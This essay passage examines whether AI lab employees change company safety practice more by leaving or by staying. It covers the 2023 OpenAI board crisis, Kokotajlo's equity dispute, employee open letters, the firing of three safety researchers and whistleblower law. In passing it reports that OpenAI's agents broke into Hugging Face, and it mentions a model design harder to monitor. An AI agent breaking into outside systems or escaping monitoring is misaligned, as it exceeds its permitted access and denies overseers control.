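They also created a competitor. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, which it held back partly for fear of starting a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI heard rumours of it that November, and that OpenAI's leaders told their staff to launch a chatbot of their own, which became ChatGPT, within weeks. If that account is right, the departure made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI might have launched a chatbot soon afterwards anyway, since Google was working on them too.

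Founding a rival laboratory was an unusual kind of exit, because Hirschman's dissatisfied customer switches to a firm that already exists. Competition between firms usually leads to better products. Competition between AI laboratories does too, but it also means that a laboratory can fall behind if it takes time to test carefully. A researcher who leaves for a university or a government institute doesn't add to this competition.

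### When almost everyone threatened to leave

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat on the board.

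The threat worked because the staff had somewhere to go and the board would have been overseeing a company of fewer than 70 employees if everyone who signed had left.

People have suggested several motives. Many employees liked Altman, and many were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself. They also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value that spring. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. *Business Insider* reported that some staff felt pressure from colleagues to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft, so some signers may have been bluffing.

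We can't tell how much each motive mattered, because loyalty, fear and money were all reasons to sign. A better test would be a revolt that cost the participants money, such as a threat to leave unless the company cancelled a profitable launch.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about two days during the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, so the staff did not simply choose ambition over safety. But the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was supposed to be a safeguard, and the staff overrode it in five days. This is the clearest case of laboratory employees forcing a change by threatening to leave, and the change weakened a check on the company.

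### Two million dollars and a signature

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, and risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said the equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

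Because OpenAI's terms put at risk shares that Kokotajlo had already earned, they were a price on speaking as well as on leaving.

In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. But Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested shares. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their vested shares and released nearly all of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

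This is good evidence that people who leave can change a company, because within days OpenAI dropped the terms they had objected to. Kokotajlo's refusal wasn't the only cause, though. OpenAI kept its terms for weeks after he refused and gave way only when the press reported the story, helped by leaked documents. It also gave up very little, since letting former employees criticise the company is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

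#### The right to warn

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

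The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked companies to commit not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked for commitments to support open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

Platformer objected that the signers gave few details of what had alarmed them. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but the signers were complaining partly about confidentiality agreements. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

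### The letter of July 2026

Two years later, a much larger group spoke up without threatening to leave. On 28 July 2026, employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

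The letter didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many signers didn't want a pause, only the option of one. The signers argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. This is also the premise of the race argument, but the signers used it to ask for a way out of the race.

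Junior employees signed, and so did senior people, including Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduced one observer's count of signatories at each company by the end of the first day, with workforce sizes estimated from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Estimated workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
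| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the workforces include many people in sales and operations. Even so, the letter had far less support than the revolt of 2023, when more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed. OpenAI has grown more than tenfold since then, so organising a similar threat would be much harder.

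Even so, nearly a quarter of the first-day signers (267 of 1,134) kept their names off the public list, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic's own chief executive had signed the same statement. Some of the anonymous signers may have wanted to avoid strangers online, but others may have worried about their next employer.

Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. He presumably kept looking for them, since signing the letter did not commit anyone to further action. That lack of commitment is a weakness if you think the signers should stop, but it is probably why so many of them signed.

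Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, called the letter decent but too soft. He compared the signers to engineers who think a bridge may well collapse but start their joint statement by praising how it could improve commutes. thezvi replied that the letter was vague on purpose, and that this got people who disagree about the size of the danger to sign it. Both have a point, because a broad letter is good evidence that many staff are worried but weak evidence of what they would accept.

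#### What the letter led to

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had raised the subject with the White House. The letter was therefore closer to a joint appeal by staff and management than to a protest. Managers who want regulation can use such a letter to show politicians that the labs' own engineers are frightened, and to pass responsibility for slowing down to the government.

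The letter did not define the tools, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, and others began to suggest some. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to control when American companies may develop AI above a given level of ability, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argued that America could start before any treaty, because slower American laboratories would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy and fewer secrets to steal. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the laboratories to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately.

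President Trump was less receptive. In mid-September he dismissed the push for guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and regulation as a handicap.

On 12 September, six weeks after the letter, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to what an employee has. Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic that day. By then Coxon had resigned, and the evaluation nonprofit METR had published a report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The letter may have contributed to the promises, but any of these events could have prompted them without it.

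### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped run the programme that builds the case for a model's safety, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

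OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

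In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says his job was to communicate with METR, and that the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had done so. Balesni says he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, that senior people knew, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI objected to her having opened an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

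Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. A laboratory has secrets worth protecting, and an employee can sincerely care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. OpenAI could make its account more believable by showing an independent investigator the rules in force at the time and how it had treated other staff who broke them. If it had let similar breaches pass by employees who weren't dealing with outside evaluators, its denial would look much weaker.

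The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's real motive than on what staff think it was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the rules for the investigation were still developing while they worked on it, and that employees are now guessing what is allowed. A researcher who doesn't know which conversations could end her career will probably talk less. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of OpenAI's models paused until it had independent oversight.

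### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives the "Right to Warn" signers some of what they wanted. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A laboratory may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists, but it doesn't have to involve a crime.

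Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and tell whoever files one what they are doing about it.

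The act leaves some large gaps in its protection of employees. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify, because managing risk wasn't his job. Korbak probably would have, but the act doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it offers little protection for the conversations with METR that he says he lost his job over.

Congress had passed nothing comparable by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to widen its current proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the best known of these, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and stop companies from making employees sign those rights away. By September 2026, it was competing with dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles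 with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

An older federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, may help in some cases. It bars public companies, which now include Anthropic, from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. An engineer who believed the company was hiding a danger from investors might be able to use it, but one who thought the company was openly taking too large a risk could not, since Anthropic already warns of existential risk in its prospectus.

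Even good laws may not help much, because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Few people outside the company could tell who was right, and a colleague deciding whether to object would have to consider that she might have been dismissed for objecting.

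### How would we know that a departure worked?

The best evidence that leaving achieved more than staying would be a company refusing an employee's specific request, such as a month's delay or the end of a contract clause, and then granting it after she left. Internal messages or accounts from the people who made the decision would also show that her departure was a reason. The evidence would be stronger if a similar laboratory that had lost nobody had kept its old policy. The change would also have to last beyond the bad publicity.

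Timing alone is poor evidence that a resignation caused a safety measure, because laboratories announce such measures often. If a laboratory has a 30% chance of announcing one in any given month, the chance that it will do so within a month after at least one of five unrelated resignations is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even if the resignations have no effect.

By this standard, the change to OpenAI's exit agreements is the best case for leaving, though a journalist deserves much of the credit. The aftermath of Jan Leike's resignation is less convincing. Eleven days after his public complaint in May 2024, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee, but Altman was one of its first members, and a committee might do nothing about the problems Leike had described. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven met a specific demand, but far more employees had signed the letter than had resigned,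 so it is better evidence for staying and objecting.

Former employees can also keep objecting after they leave. In 2025, several former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, publicly opposed the company's plan to free itself from its nonprofit's control, and some filed a brief in court, as Fortune reported. That May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to cause it serious trouble. The former employees could argue in public more freely than current staff, and they knew what OpenAI had told recruits about the nonprofit, so they may have influenced those officials.

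The evidence for staying is no better. If Hubinger talked his colleagues out of a dangerous experiment, nobody outside Anthropic would hear about it, and he might not know whether they would have gone ahead without his objection. Such successes are easy for people who stay to overestimate and for people who leave to overlook. There is no public evidence that any single resignation has made a frontier laboratory delay or abandon a model, and hardly any that a single employee has achieved this by staying.
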